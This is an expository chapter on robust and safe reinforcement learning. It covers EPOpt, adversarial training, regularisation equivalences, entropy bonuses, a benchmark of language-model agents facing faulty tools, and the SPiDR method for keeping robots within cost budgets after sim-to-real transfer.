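
Rajeswaran and colleagues designed EPOpt to approximate the CVaR objective. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw 240 sets of simulator parameters from the randomisation distribution.
2. Run the current policy once in each of these simulators, for up to 1,000 steps.
3. Keep the fraction $\alpha$ of runs with the lowest returns. With $\alpha=0.1$, that is 24 runs.
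4. Update the policy with an ordinary policy-gradient step that uses only those runs.

EPOpt runs each simulator only once, so a run can rank among the worst because of an unlucky start as well as a difficult model. Training therefore gives extra weight to both.

The main test robot was a one-legged hopper with four rigid parts and three joints. It earned reward for forward speed and for every time step on which it stayed up. The first test varied only the torso's mass. Policies trained at a single mass of 3, 6 or 9 became unstable at slightly different masses, and the hopper fell when moving forward. A policy trained with EPOpt on masses with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5 worked well at every mass between 3 and 9.

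The team then varied torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia together, and tested each policy on a grid of parameter values.

| Training | Mean return | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model only | 1,710 | 414 | 646 | 1,323 |
| All runs ($\alpha=1$) | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,928 | 3,461 |
| Worst 50% | 3,122 | 1,196 | 1,969 | 3,430 |
| Worst 20% | 3,097 | 1,833 | 3,259 | 3,362 |
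| Worst 10% | 3,063 | 2,848 | 3,223 | 3,286 |
| Worst 5% | 2,889 | 2,633 | 2,841 | 2,939 |

A return above roughly 2,500 means that the hopper moved forward for the whole episode without falling. By that measure, the hopper fell in more than half of the tests after nominal training, in more than a quarter after training on all runs, and in fewer than a tenth after training on the worst 10% of runs. Randomisation produced nearly all the improvement in the mean return. Focusing on the worst runs then raised the low returns but reduced the mean by 5%.

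The choice of $\alpha$ matters. Training on the worst half did not improve the 10th percentile, and training on the worst 5% gave lower returns throughout the table than training on the worst 10%. At 5%, each update uses only 12 runs, which may have made training too noisy. The table does not show how much results vary between training runs, so small differences may be due to chance. Even at the best setting, the hopper sometimes fell. If falls are unacceptable, engineers can also impose an explicit safety limit.

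Results were similar for the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner. In another test, Rajeswaran and colleagues fixed the hopper's torso mass at 6 during training and varied only the other three parameters. The policy still worked over a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when training had varied the mass. This is encouraging evidence that protection against some errors extends to others. However, the error was still in a parameter that the simulator included, so the test does not show what would happen if the simulator lacked a physical effect altogether.

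EPOpt also discards most of the experience it generates, nine tenths at $\alpha=0.1$. Starting with a small $\alpha$ makes learning unstable, because an untrained hopper's worst runs contain little success to learn from. The team therefore trained on all 240 runs in each of the first 100 rounds, and on only the worst fraction in the next 100.

### A second policy that pushes

EPOpt can vary only the parameters that someone has thought to list. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list with forces, because many model errors have the same effect as an extra push. Suppose a policy applies a force $u$ to a block that is 20% heavier than its nominal mass $m$. Its acceleration is

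$$\frac{u}{1.2\,m}=\frac{u-u/6}{m},$$

so the heavy block moves exactly like the nominal one with an opposing force of $u/6$. A policy that can withstand such forces can therefore cope with the extra mass.

The forces come from a second policy, the adversary. At each step, both policies observe the state $s_t$. The robot's policy $\pi$ chooses an action $a_t$, and the adversary $\nu$ chooses a force $f_t$. The adversary's reward is the robot's reward with the sign reversed, which makes the training a zero-sum game:

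$$\max_\pi\;\min_\nu\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t,f_t)\Big].$$

The robot's policy trains for a few rounds while the adversary stays fixed, then the adversary trains while the policy stays fixed, and the cycle repeats. If the adversary never changed, the robot could overfit to one pattern of pushes.

The designers decide where the forces act and how strong they can be. The adversary pushed the hopper's foot, both feet of a two-legged walker, and the torso and feet of the half-cheetah. The limit on force acts much like $\alpha$ in EPOpt. With a limit of zero, the method is ordinary training, and raising the limit shifts the training towards worse outcomes.

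The adversary learned pushes that made physical sense. On a pendulum balanced on a stationary cart, it pushed the pendulum further in the direction it was already leaning. It pushed against the hopper's motion in the air, and pushed to counteract gravity and reduce friction when the hopper's foot was on the ground.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with the adversary and 50 without, and first tested them without any pushes. On the half-cheetah, the best policy trained with the adversary scored 5,444 and the best trained without it scored 5,093. On the walker, the scores were 5,854 and 5,418. On the hopper and a swimming robot, the best policy trained with the adversary scored about 1% lower than the best trained without it. The average score was higher with the adversary on all four tasks. With the racing drones, by contrast, more randomisation always lowered the return in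 the nominal simulator. Ordinary training often failed to find a stable gait on Pinto and colleagues' tasks, and the pushes may have helped training avoid poor gaits.

Pinto and colleagues then changed the robots' mass and friction, which had been constant in training. For most combinations, the adversarially trained hopper and half-cheetah earned much more reward than those trained without disturbances, so the pushes also protected against errors in these parameters. But undisturbed training was the only comparison, so the results do not show whether learned pushes work better than random ones or than varying the mass directly.

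Forces also cannot simulate every error. A push on the foot does not corrupt a sensor reading, so this training gives no practice with sensor noise. It also does not supply missing information. The pacing Laikago without a velocity estimate still failed after training with random sideways pushes.

### When a worst case equals a penalty

For the linear regulator, guarding against the worst model in a small range was roughly equivalent to adding a penalty to the nominal cost. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) proves an exact equivalence of this kind for problems with finitely many states and actions. Statisticians had long known similar results for classification and regression, but few researchers had studied them in reinforcement learning. An extended version of the paper, *Twice Regularized Markov Decision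 Processes* (2023), lists only four other works that did.

A hypothetical robot with two states, upright and fallen, illustrates the result. While upright, it can use a fast gait that earns a reward of 2 per step or a slow one that earns 1. Once it falls, it cannot get up and earns no further reward.

Suppose first that only the rewards are uncertain. The real rewards of the two gaits differ from the nominal ones by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, and all we know is that $\delta_1^2+\delta_2^2\le b^2$. If the policy uses the gaits with probabilities $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, the error changes its expected reward by $\pi_1\delta_1+\pi_2\delta_2$. The most harmful error points directly against the vector of probabilities and costs

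$$b\,\|\pi\|=b\sqrt{\pi_1^2+\pi_2^2}.$$

The worst-case reward is therefore the nominal reward minus $b\|\pi\|$. The penalty is $b$ for a policy that always uses the same gait and $0.71\,b$ for one that uses each half the time. If the policy always uses one gait, an error can do the most harm by affecting that gait alone. Derman and colleagues show that the same holds in every state of a larger problem, so there is no need to search for the worst rewards.

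Errors in how the state changes require a second penalty. If $c$ is the radius of the set of possible errors in the transition probabilities, the full penalty in each state is

$$b\,\|\pi\|+c\,\gamma\,\|v\|\,\|\pi\|,$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which later rewards count less and $v$ lists the worst-case value of every state. The value of a state is the total future reward that the policy can expect from it. Suppose that the robot always uses the fast gait, stays upright with probability 0.95 per step, and has $\gamma=0.9$. Being upright is then worth 13.8. With $c=0.05$ and no error in the rewards, the penalty reduces this to 10.5, exactly the value if the robot stayed upright with probability 0.90. The penalty grows with $v$ because a fall costs more when the robot has more future reward to lose.

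The set covers any small error in the rewards or transition probabilities, including errors that no simulator parameter could produce. It is also pessimistic, because the formula allows changes after which the probabilities no longer add up to 1. If any probability lost from staying upright had to be added to the probability of falling, a radius of 0.05 would permit a shift of only 0.035.

More importantly, the set lets the error in each state vary independently of the errors elsewhere, an assumption called rectangularity. Real errors are often linked. Suppose a robot with a heavy torso loses 10 points at take-off and none on landing, while one with a light torso loses none at take-off and 10 on landing. Either robot loses 10 points in total. But a rectangular set also includes a robot that is heavy at take-off and light on landing, so its worst case is a loss of 20. Training becomes too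 cautious because worst-case errors chosen separately in each state don't average out. Redrawing the parameter at every step in the linear regulator made training too lenient, because those errors were random and did average out. Without rectangularity, however, finding the best worst-case policy can be computationally intractable, and only special kinds of linked sets are known to be manageable.

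The equivalence makes robust planning faster. On a 5 × 5 grid, Derman and colleagues computed a robust policy in 0.03 seconds with the penalty and in 98 to 119 seconds by solving for the worst case at every step. Ordinary planning took 0.01 seconds. The guarantees for the penalty method require a small radius, however. With $\gamma=0.99$ and 10,000 states, $c$ cannot exceed about 0.0001. The Wasserstein methods used in option hedging instead measure the distance between whole probability distributions.

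### What an entropy bonus protects against

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms already include a similar term, a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices over the available actions. Developers introduced the bonus mainly to encourage exploration, but many suspected that it also made policies more robust. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that it makes policies more robust to certain errors.

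Their result for rewards applies to the same two gaits. Let $r_1=2$ and $r_2=1$ be the nominal rewards, and let the real rewards $\tilde r_1$ and $\tilde r_2$ be any pair that satisfies

$$e^{\,r_1-\tilde r_1}+e^{\,r_2-\tilde r_2}\le 2.$$

The nominal rewards satisfy this condition. One gait's reward can be lower than nominal, by up to 0.69, but only if the other's is higher. The most harmful pair lowers each reward by $\log(2\pi_i)$, so it reduces the reward of the gait that the policy uses more. Substituting this into the expected reward gives

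$$\pi_1r_1+\pi_2r_2+\mathcal{H}(\pi)-\log 2,$$

where $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy. This is the usual objective with an entropy bonus, apart from a constant. The policy that maximises the bonus-adjusted reward is therefore also the one with the best worst case over this set.

| Use of the fast gait | Nominal reward | Worst reward, Derman's set with $b=1.5$ | Worst reward, entropy set |
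|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.31 |
| Three times in four | 1.75 | 0.56 | 1.62 |
| Half the time | 1.50 | 0.44 | 1.50 |

The best policy uses the fast gait about 77% of the time for Derman's set and 73% for the entropy set.

The result for dynamics is weaker. Suppose the robot's chance of staying upright at each step is 0.95 in the simulator but 0.90 in reality. A run of 20 upright steps is then only 34% as likely in reality as in the simulator. Taking logarithms turns this ratio into 20 equal deductions of 0.054, one for each step, so an error in the dynamics becomes a change in the reward, which the first result covers. Because of the logarithm, training must use a modified reward, based on the logarithm of the original reward plus a bonus for states where the next step is hard to predict. Eysenbach and Levine prove that the entropy objective with this reward is a lower bound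 on the worst-case return. Calculating the modified reward may require a good model of the dynamics, unless the dynamics are equally random everywhere.

The set covers dynamics that do not make the simulator's likely transitions much less likely. Its limit applies to the average over an episode, so it allows large errors in a few states or small ones in many. The limit grows with the policy's entropy, so a larger entropy bonus gives more protection. The guarantee applies only if the policy keeps varying its actions after training. It does not cover a wall that blocks a previously likely movement.

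Eysenbach and Levine nevertheless found that the bonus helped with obstacles. A simulated arm trained with it pushed a puck to its target by many routes and often got past a new barrier. The arm trained without it always used the same route and almost always hit the barrier. In a simulated peg-insertion task, a search program moved the hole to the worst position within a given distance. Both arms nearly always succeeded when the shift was small. Only the arm trained with the bonus succeeded at 1.5 and 2 cm, and neither succeeded beyond that. When the team changed the robots' masses, a large bonus did at least as well as two methods that use an adversary. A small bonus gave little protection against sudden shifts of the puck.

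### Instability in a linear problem

Pinto and colleagues warned that an adversary with too much force could always prevent the robot from achieving its task. The robot would then see only failures and learn nothing. In 2020, Zhang, Hu and Başar, in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, showed that alternating training can also fail in a linear problem with a single state variable, even though a good solution exists. Their example is

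$$x_{t+1}=2.7\,x_t-0.45\,u_t-0.15\,w_t,$$

where the controller sets $u_t=-Kx_t$ and the adversary sets $w_t=-Lx_t$. The deviation is therefore multiplied by $2.7+0.45K+0.15L$ at each step, and the system is stable if this factor is between −1 and 1. The cost per step is $x_t^2+u_t^2-2.0736\,w_t^2$. The controller minimises it and the adversary maximises it, so the last term charges the adversary for strong disturbances. The game has a stable solution at $K=-5.50$ and $L=0.88$.

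Training can fail if it starts from an unsuitable controller, even one that is stable on its own. With $K=-4.6$ and no adversary, the factor is 0.63 and the system is stable. As $L$ rises towards 2.47, the factor approaches 1 and the cost grows without limit, because the harm from the disturbance outweighs the penalty on it. The adversary therefore has no best response, and training it makes the system unstable.

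Training can still fail from a better starting point if each side trains for too long against a fixed opponent. With $K=-6.6$, the adversary does have a best response, $L=-2.56$. If the adversary then stays fixed, its charge grows with the square of the deviation, so the controller can lower the total cost by letting the deviation grow until the charge outweighs everything else. Training moves $K$ towards about −2.92, where the system becomes unstable. The controller exploits a flaw in the training game, much as policies exploit flaws in simulators.

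Zhang and colleagues fix both problems with a double loop. After every small change to the controller, the algorithm trains the adversary to its best response before changing the controller again. If the first controller can withstand its worst adversary, every later one can too, and training converges to the solution of the game. *Model-Free μ Synthesis via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2021) builds on the same algorithm to design controllers for several kinds of model error at once. But the proof relies on linear dynamics. With neural networks, training is not guaranteed to find the adversary's best response, and searching for it after every update takes a lot of computation.

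### Limiting the adversary

Most later methods limit the adversary in other ways besides capping its force. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out that when a system is hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller. An adversary that is too strong can even make the final policy less robust. Their method adds a constraint from control theory that keeps the system stable during training.

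Other methods limit how often or how skilfully the adversary acts. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) describes one version in which the adversary occasionally takes over the robot's action and another in which it alters every action slightly. Eysenbach and Levine compared both versions with the entropy bonus. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) adjusts a penalty on the adversary so that the training conditions become harder as the policy improves. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) starts with an adversary that acts partly at random and gradually makes it more precise. Automatic domain randomisation similarly increases the difficulty as the policy improves.

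More recent work also addresses critics, the networks that estimate future return. Their errors grow when an adversary disturbs the training. *UACER* (2025) uses a group of critics to steady the estimates. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses two critics and penalises disagreement between them. Algorithms with two critics usually rely on the lower estimate to avoid overestimating the return, so the estimates become too low when the critics disagree widely.

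Wu and colleagues also make the adversary's reward depend on how close the robot is to failure. If $r$ is the robot's reward, the adversary receives

$$-\big(r+R(s)\big),$$

where the risk $R(s)$ is zero in safe states and rises when, for example, the torso drops below a set height. In a simulated running task, the team compared this rule with an adversary that ignored risk and one that pushed harder when the walker was close to falling. Over five random seeds, weakening the adversary in risky states gave the highest returns and the least variation, while strengthening it badly destabilised training. Without the risk term, the walker spent much of its training in a low, tilted position and barely moved.

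Under this rule, the adversary loses reward whenever the walker is in a risky state, which discourages it from pushing the walker into one. Training may then include too few near-falls for the walker to learn to recover from them. Wu and colleagues report that their method produced more robust controllers than earlier adversarial methods did in simulated control tasks, which suggests that training still included enough difficult situations, at least for those tasks.

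Even without an adversary, too much difficulty at once can hurt training. Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026), in *Continual Uncertainty Learning for Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems*, argue that randomising many kinds of error together makes policies overcautious and slow to learn. They introduce the errors one after another and add a penalty that discourages the network from forgetting how to handle earlier ones. A conventional controller provides basic performance throughout, so the network only has to learn corrections. In simulations of vibration in a car's powertrain, the resulting controller was more robust than those trained with other learning methods.

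### Language-model agents with faulty tools

The same approach works for software agents. A tool-using agent is a language model that receives a request and a list of functions, such as a weather search, and chooses which one to call and with what inputs. Developers usually train and test agents with clear requests and reliable tools, but tools in real use have confusing names and sometimes return errors. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, treat this difference as a reality gap. They took 199 clean tasks from five existing benchmarks and altered them in 22 ways, each based on a documented failure. The alterations fall into four groups:

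| Group | Types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 4 | Typing errors, rephrased requests or tool descriptions |
| Extra tools | 6 | A second tool with the same name but the wrong inputs |
| Misleading tool information | 6 | A wrong tool whose name ends in "Fast" although its description lists a higher cost |
| Errors during use | 6 | The first call times out or returns a server error |

Across 21 models, changes in wording reduced accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, while misleading tool information reduced it by about 40 points and errors during use by about 30. Larger models were not consistently more robust. In one family, misleading information reduced accuracy by 51 points in the 32-billion-parameter model and 43 in the 8-billion-parameter model. Most of the models were small and open, so these results may not apply to the strongest current systems.

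Zhou and colleagues then retrained a 3-billion-parameter model with an existing reinforcement-learning recipe. They changed only the training tasks, replacing either half or all of about 4,000 clean tasks with altered ones. They split the altered tasks equally among the 16 types of alteration in the first three groups, so changed wording, which has only four types, supplied fewer tasks than the other two groups. This is domain randomisation over deliberately difficult cases. Unlike EPOpt, it does not check which cases the model currently does worst on.

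| Accuracy on | Clean training | Half altered | All altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tasks | 63.8% | 65.8% | 64.3% |
| Changed wording | 61.8% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Extra tools | 49.5% | 50.6% | 49.6% |
| Misleading tool information | 18.8% | 29.4% | 31.2% |
| Errors during use | 32.3% | 42.6% | 41.2% |

Training on altered tasks did not measurably reduce accuracy on clean ones, although 199 clean tasks are too few to rule out a loss of several points. When every training task was altered, accuracy over all the altered tasks rose from 40.4% to 46.3%, close to the 47.0% of a tool-using model with 14 billion parameters. Training with extra tools did not help on tasks with extra tools, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model is too small to tell such tools apart.

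The improvement on errors during use is more surprising, because training included no such errors. Failures fell from 808 to 702 in 1,194 tests. The retrained model stopped without making a second call in about 240 tests, down from 380, and made a wrong second call in about 462, up from 428. It therefore tried again more often, and a slightly larger share of its second calls were correct (52%, compared with 47% before).

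Another test measured how well training protects against alterations it did not include. Training on only changed wording and extra tools raised accuracy with misleading information from 18.8% to 23.0%. A training set of the same size that included misleading information raised it to 30.3%. About a third of the improvement was therefore possible without training on misleading information.

The margins of error in the study reflect the limited number of test tasks, not variation between training runs. The tests also cover only single requests. The scoring favours persistence, because a model gets full credit if it calls the correct tool again after an error. Retrying is sensible after a timeout, but in real use it would achieve nothing if the call had failed because of an invalid login.

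## A race car and a quadruped under safety limits: what averages conceal

Training on the worst cases makes falls and crashes rarer but sets no limit on them. An engineer who needs a limit can measure harm separately from reward, so that extra speed cannot make up for extra collisions. At each step, the simulator then computes a cost, such as 1 for a collision, as well as the reward. If $C(\pi,\xi)$ is the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ in a simulator with parameters $\xi$, and $J(\pi,\xi)$ is again its expected return, domain randomisation with a budget $d$ solves

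$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[C(\pi,\xi)\big]\le d.$$

This budget applies to an average over simulators, but the robot has to work in a single real system. Suppose a policy's cost is 2 in nine equally likely simulators and 22 in the tenth. Its average cost of 4 meets a budget of 5, but on a robot that resembles the tenth simulator, its cost would be more than four times the budget. Each $C$ is also an average over episodes, so even a policy that meets its budget may crash occasionally.

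### Close simulators and an unsafe policy

A CVaR or worst-case limit would give the tenth simulator more weight, but no weighting helps if all the simulators contain the same error. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three states. From the start state, each of two actions can lead to a busy state or an idle one, where the robot then stays. Each step in the busy state earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1, while the idle state gives neither. If each later step counts 10% less than the one before, reaching the busy state adds 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 to both the return and the total cost.

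Let every simulator understate the chance of reaching the busy state by 0.1, and let the budget be 5.4.

| Action | Chance of busy state, simulated | Return and cost, simulated | Chance of busy state, real | Cost, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 6.3 |
| Second | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 5.4 |

The simulators are identical, so every randomisation distribution over them leads to the same policy. Training selects the first action, which has the higher return and just meets the budget in simulation, but in the real system its cost is 6.3. Choosing between the actions at random is also unsafe, because any use of the first action raises the real cost above 5.4, so the only safe policy is to always take the second action.

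The policy exceeds its budget by less as the simulators improve. With an error of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the example's budget becomes 4.59 and the real cost 4.68. The policy fails because training uses the whole budget and leaves no margin for model error.

### From a bound to a penalty

As and colleagues calculate how large the margin must be. They measure the error in a simulator's prediction by the Wasserstein distance $W_\xi(s,a)$, the least average distance by which one would have to move the simulated next states to match the real ones. If both systems are deterministic, this is the distance between the two next states. Let $L$ be the most that the real system's expected future cost can change per unit of distance between states. An error at one step then changes the later cost by at most $\gamma L W_\xi(s,a)$, where $\gamma$ is the factor by which later steps count less. Adding up these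 errors over the episode gives

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[C(\pi,\xi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[W_\xi(s,a)\big],$$

where the last average covers the states that the policy visits in simulation, with earlier steps counting more. In the three-state example, the second term is 0.9, so the bound is 6.3, exactly the real cost.

The second term accumulates step by step, so training can treat it as an extra cost in each state. A policy can then reduce it by avoiding states where the simulator is inaccurate. But nobody can compute $W_\xi$ or $L$ without data from the real system. As and colleagues therefore use the disagreement among randomised simulators as a substitute. From the same state and action, $n$ simulators predict next states $s_1,\dots,s_n$. The penalty depends on the variance of these predictions, summed over the components of the state:

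$$v(s,a)=\sum_j \operatorname{Var}\big(s_{1,j},\dots,s_{n,j}\big),\qquad \tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a).$$

Suppose the simulated cars differ only in engine strength $k$, and a throttle setting $u$ adds $ku$ to the speed at each step. The variance of the next speed is then $u^2$ times the variance of $k$, so full throttle incurs four times the penalty of half throttle, and coasting incurs none. In a simulated cart-pole task, As and colleagues found that disagreement generally grew with the force applied. For any nonzero force, it was highest when the pole was near upright, where small differences quickly grow.

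The method, SPiDR (short for sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomisation), adds two steps to ordinary randomised training:

1. Draw a batch of simulators from the randomisation distribution, and draw $n$ further parameter settings for each.
2. Run the policy in each simulator of the batch.
3. At every step, also compute the next state under the $n$ further settings, starting from the same state and action.
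4. Add $\lambda$ times the variance of these $n$ predictions to the cost, then continue from the original simulator's next state.
5. Train on the recorded runs with any reinforcement-learning method that can handle a budget.

One such method, CRPO, updates the policy to lower its cost when the estimated cost exceeds the budget and to raise its return otherwise. In tests on three simulated walking and running robots, As and colleagues varied $n$ from 1 to 128. The policies stayed within budget on all three robots when $n$ was at least 8, and raising $n$ as high as 32 added little to the training time.

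### What the guarantee assumes

As and colleagues prove that if the penalty is at least as large as the model error requires in every state, any policy that meets the penalised budget in simulation also meets the original budget in the real system. The proof assumes that such a policy exists, that the model error is finite, and that future cost changes smoothly with the state. The last assumption is demanding for a car that passes close to an obstacle, where $L$ may be very large because a centimetre can make the difference between crashing and not crashing.

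A second theorem relates the model error to the variance. With high probability,

$$\max_{\xi}W_\xi(s,a)\;\le\;c_1\,v(s,a)+r_n+c_2\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $r_n$ is a sampling error that shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The number $\varepsilon$ limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the real system, and of each simulator, from the average of all the simulators. The theorem also assumes that the state space is bounded and that the simulators' predictions vary by some minimum amount in every state.

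Using more simulators shrinks $r_n$ but leaves $c_2\varepsilon$, which includes errors that the simulators share. Because the variance has a minimum, a large enough $\lambda$ would also cover this term, but an engineer would need to know $\varepsilon$ to choose $\lambda$. The theorem also does not apply directly to a deterministic simulator with a continuously varying parameter. Each version of such a simulator predicts a single next state, but the average of all versions gives that state zero probability, so the divergence is infinite.

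### The car and the quadruped

The real-world tests used a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1 quadruped. The car had to reach a goal while avoiding three obstacles. Hitting an obstacle incurred a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy, so faster crashes counted more, and leaving the arena incurred a cost of 1 per time step. The quadruped had to follow commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost of 1 for each time step in which any joint went beyond 75% of its limit, because large joint movements can make the legs hit each other.

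As and colleagues trained every policy in simulation, then ran five trials with the car and ten with the Go1. With plain domain randomisation, both robots stayed within the budget in simulation but went far over it in reality. With SPiDR, both stayed within it in reality. The Go1 result was the same when the team used a different reinforcement-learning algorithm.

The Go1's return fell by a similar amount from simulation to reality with either method, so comparing returns alone would not have shown that one policy was overextending the joints. The car, by contrast, scored higher with SPiDR. Under plain randomisation it often overshot the goal, while the more cautious SPiDR policy drove more slowly and stopped in the right place. Caution can therefore improve the task score if the simulator makes fast movements look more reliable than they are.

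The tests involved some tuning on the real robots. As and colleagues recommend starting with a $\lambda$ that makes the penalty about as large as the cost, then lowering it on the real system until the measured cost is close to the budget. If the first value is large enough, the robot is safe from its first run, and the later runs only improve its performance. The team tried four non-zero values on the car, from 45 to 65, and found that 45 met the budget with good performance. Plain randomisation had no comparable setting to adjust.

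As and colleagues also tested two simpler remedies on the car. The first was to widen the range of throttle strengths in training from 0.4–0.6 to as much as 0.1–0.9, but the car still exceeded the budget in a sim-to-sim test. The second was to train with a tighter budget. Training budgets of 7.5 and 0 reduced the cost on the real car but did not bring it within the limit, and at 0, training never found a policy that met the budget even in simulation. A tighter budget also applies the same margin everywhere, whereas SPiDR's penalty is largest where the predictions differ most.

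### The comparison with RAMU

The main competing method in these tests was RAMU (risk-averse model uncertainty), which Queeney and Benosman (2023) proposed in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*. RAMU considers a range of possible dynamics and gives more weight to those with high cost or low reward, much as CVaR does. Queeney and Benosman prove that this is equivalent to guarding against the worst distribution in a set of probability distributions over models. This is milder than guarding against the worst single model. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) reports that RAMU stayed safe in 80% of simulated test environments, compared with 87% for a method that guards against the worst model, but that RAMU earned slightly more reward.

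On the real Go1, RAMU followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial without falling. This result is weak evidence about the two ways of handling risk, because RAMU's standard version collects its data only in the nominal simulator. As and colleagues suspect that the lack of randomisation caused the falls, but they did not test RAMU with it. In four simulated tasks with moderate model errors, the two methods performed about equally well.

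### Errors that every simulator shares

The most serious objection to SPiDR comes from its own three-state example. The simulators there are identical, so comparing them cannot reveal the error they share. Their sampled next states vary only because each action's outcome is random, with a variance of 0.24 for the first action and 0.25 for the second. If we apply the penalty anyway, training chooses the safe policy only when $\lambda$ is exactly 3.6. With a smaller value, training still uses the first action some of the time, and with a larger one, no policy meets the budget. In a deterministic version with identical simulators, the penalty would be zero for every $\lambda$.

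The same problem arises wherever people use disagreement to estimate error. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) points out that if analysts ignore the possibility that all their models are wrong, their uncertainty estimate omits that error. *MOPO* (2020) used neural networks that learned a system's dynamics from recordings, and compared two ways of penalising reward where the networks were uncertain. Penalising disagreement among the networks worked about as well on standard benchmarks as penalising the variance they predicted, but worse on tasks unlike the recordings. According to *Biased Dreams* (2026), researchers usually take agreement among such networks as evidence that they are accurate.

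Recent measurements show that disagreement between models can be an unreliable measure of their error. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), the correlation between disagreement and actual error was 0.68 in situations like those in the training data, but only 0.03 under random actions. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested networks that predict a robot's motion. Even for independently trained networks, actual error 100 steps ahead was 5.2 times what their disagreement implied, and a range that should have contained the true outcome 68% of the time contained it 15% of the time. For networks that shared some of their layers, disagreement understated the error by about twice as much.

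SPiDR's simulators differ because an engineer varied their parameters, not because of chance in training, so these figures do not carry over directly. The figures do distinguish two kinds of failure, however. A larger $\lambda$ can correct disagreement that ranks states correctly but is too small. But if the real error is large in states where the simulators agree, raising $\lambda$ makes the policy more cautious in the wrong places.

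A sim-to-sim test with the car partly answers the objection. The training simulator used simplified equations of motion that left out the forces between tyres and ground, while the test simulator included those forces and a detailed motor model. All the training simulators therefore shared a structural error, like the missing motor effects in the legged-robot studies. Even so, SPiDR met the budget, and it was the only method tested that did. SPiDR also met the budget in all five of the other simulated tasks, where the team changed quantities at test time that had been fixed in training, such as a walker's torso length.

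SPiDR probably succeeded with the car because hard acceleration, which makes the simulators' predictions diverge by exposing their differences in throttle strength, is also when tyres are most likely to slip. Penalising disagreement between the simulators therefore reduced slip, although none of them modelled it. The penalty would not help with a slippery patch of floor that the car crosses at low speed, where the simulators would all make the same wrong prediction. As and colleagues did not test that kind of error.

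### Tests by other teams

Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, compared SPiDR with their own method, which estimates the robot's dynamics during use and becomes less cautious as the estimate improves. In one task, a simulated robot had to reach a series of goals without entering hazard zones or hitting objects. In the other, a simulated car had to follow traffic smoothly at a safe distance. They tested every policy under dynamics that differed from those in training.

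| Training | Navigation cost in training (limit 10) | Navigation cost in test | Navigation return in test | Driving cost in test (limit 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 9.7 | 29.6 | 91 | 31.0 |
| Domain randomisation | 9.6 | 35.9 | 83 | 21.6 |
| SPiDR | 10.0 | 11.2 | 43 | 18.5 |
| Han and Feng's method | 9.5 | 8.9 | 50 | 16.8 |

These results support the main claim about averages. Every method met the navigation limit in training, but domain randomisation then exceeded it more than threefold. SPiDR removed most of the excess but still ended slightly over the limit, with about half the return. Sometimes its robot stopped, which added nothing more towards the limit but abandoned the task. The comparison may understate SPiDR's performance, because Han and Feng trained with much wider ranges than As and colleagues used. Wider ranges increase the disagreement everywhere, which increases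 the penalty.

Another response is to use the cautious policy as a starting point. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) let a real race car learn with a cautious policy, trained in a simulator, as a backup. Before each action, the software adds the safety penalty so far to a pessimistic estimate of the penalty still to come if the cautious policy takes over after that action. If the total reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes control immediately. Across five repetitions, the car ended with roughly twice the cautious policy's reward and stayed within the limit throughout. This method also relies on disagreement, but among networks fitted to the car's own driving, so they can learn effects that the simulator lacks. Its guarantee still depends on the networks' error estimates being correct.

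*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) describes Dejavu, a method that checks each new policy before it controls the real system, without assessing the simulator. The check uses real-system data collected by an earlier policy already known to be safe. If the earlier policy brakes in some situation with probability 0.5 and the new one would do so with probability 0.6, a cost that follows braking is weighted by 1.2. Dejavu multiplies these weights over the steps of a run to estimate the new policy's cost, and approves the policy only if an upper confidence limit on that cost is within the budget. A poor simulator therefore leads to more rejected policies but does not weaken the guarantee.

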